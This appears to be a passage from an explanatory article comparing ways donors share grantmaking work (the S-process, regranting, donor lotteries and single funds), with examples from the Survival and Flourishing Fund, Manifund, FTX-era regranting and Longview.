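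Stein-Perlman also said that an ordinary foundation can more easily make private grants, promise future support, attach conditions and have one person follow a group for years. A recommender who serves for a few months has little power to do any of this. A staff member replied that three to six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return each year, and that permanent staff and 30 to 40 other advisers also preserve knowledge between rounds.

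Commenters added that a foundation can decide that a project should exist and then look for someone to run it. One cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology this way. Another, who does this work in reproductive genetics, finds that each grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months, and that this time is hard to justify without a promised budget. The S-process is better at choosing among existing projects than at starting new ones, so it is a poor replacement for the founder searches that Coefficient runs.

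### Regranting, lotteries and single funds

Donors who don't want to run an S-process can share the work in other ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the people involved disagree.

| Method | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|
| S-process | Each evaluator backs their favourites, and donors decide how much money each evaluator directs |
| Regranting | Each regrantor acts alone, often before the others know |
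| Donor lottery | Chance picks one donor, who decides everything |
| Single fund | The staff settle it among themselves |

Regranting is the fastest of these because only one person has to approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a form of regranting, called speculation grants, to support groups while they wait for a round that takes six to eight months. Trusted individuals approve these grants, and more than 95% of the applications that reached recommenders in past rounds had already received one. These individuals therefore also influence which applications the recommenders can disagree about.

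In one version of Habryka's platform, regrantors can get their money back. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back to the regrantor's budget. Donors can also refund part of a grant that narrowly missed being funded. Regrantors therefore run out of money unless others later come to agree with their choices. This rewards people who spot good projects early, but it may discourage them from backing a project that only they will ever understand.

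Giving individuals money to distribute can strain friendships. *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) gives second-hand reports that groups of friends had started performing for regrantors, and that one regrantor had chosen people they found attractive. The Future Fund, which the founders of FTX financed in 2022, kept its regrantors' names private to reduce this kind of distortion in the community around them. Austin Chen respects the reasoning but doubts that secrecy worked, and Manifund names its regrantors. Chen also thinks the larger mistakes of that period were failures to make good grants.

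In a donor lottery, many people pay into a pot, and the winner decides which charities receive it. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to what they put in. If 100 people contribute $5,000 each, everyone has a 1% chance of directing $500,000, so each still directs $5,000 on average. Only the winner has to research charities, and a hundred hours of research is well worth doing for $500,000, though it makes little sense for a $5,000 gift.

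A lottery lets donors pool their money without resolving their disagreements or compromising. If 30 of the 100 want a pause, there is a 30% chance that one of them will direct the whole pot, and on average their cause gets the same $150,000 as it would have without the lottery. The actual result can be very lopsided, though, which matters little for $500,000 but a great deal for larger sums. If Moskovitz and Tallinn had held a lottery for the $63 million they put into the 2026 main round, Moskovitz would have had a 46% chance of controlling all of it, and some groups that depend on Tallinn might have closed.

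Giving to a single fund, such as Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, takes the least effort. Its grantmakers may disagree among themselves, but donors see only the resulting grants. Longview explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that each grant must have a public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors. In the example with two recommenders, this test would favour the project that both quite liked, while the S-process favours the two that divided them. A donor who worries about embarrassing or harmful grants may reasonably prefer Longview's test, but one who thinks the best ideas look strange at first should choose the S-process or a regrantor.

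Running any of these systems well is expensive. According to a reply in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, one earlier S-process round cost $20,000 for each of five evaluators, plus about eight months of staff time. Few donors could justify that alone, so they have a good reason to share one platform even with people whose grants they dislike. Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% of what they give.

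Small donors can combine the methods. Habryka invites anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year to join his platform. Twenty people with $5,000 each could reach that sum by holding a lottery. The winner could then use the platform's evaluators and share the cost of projects with much larger donors.
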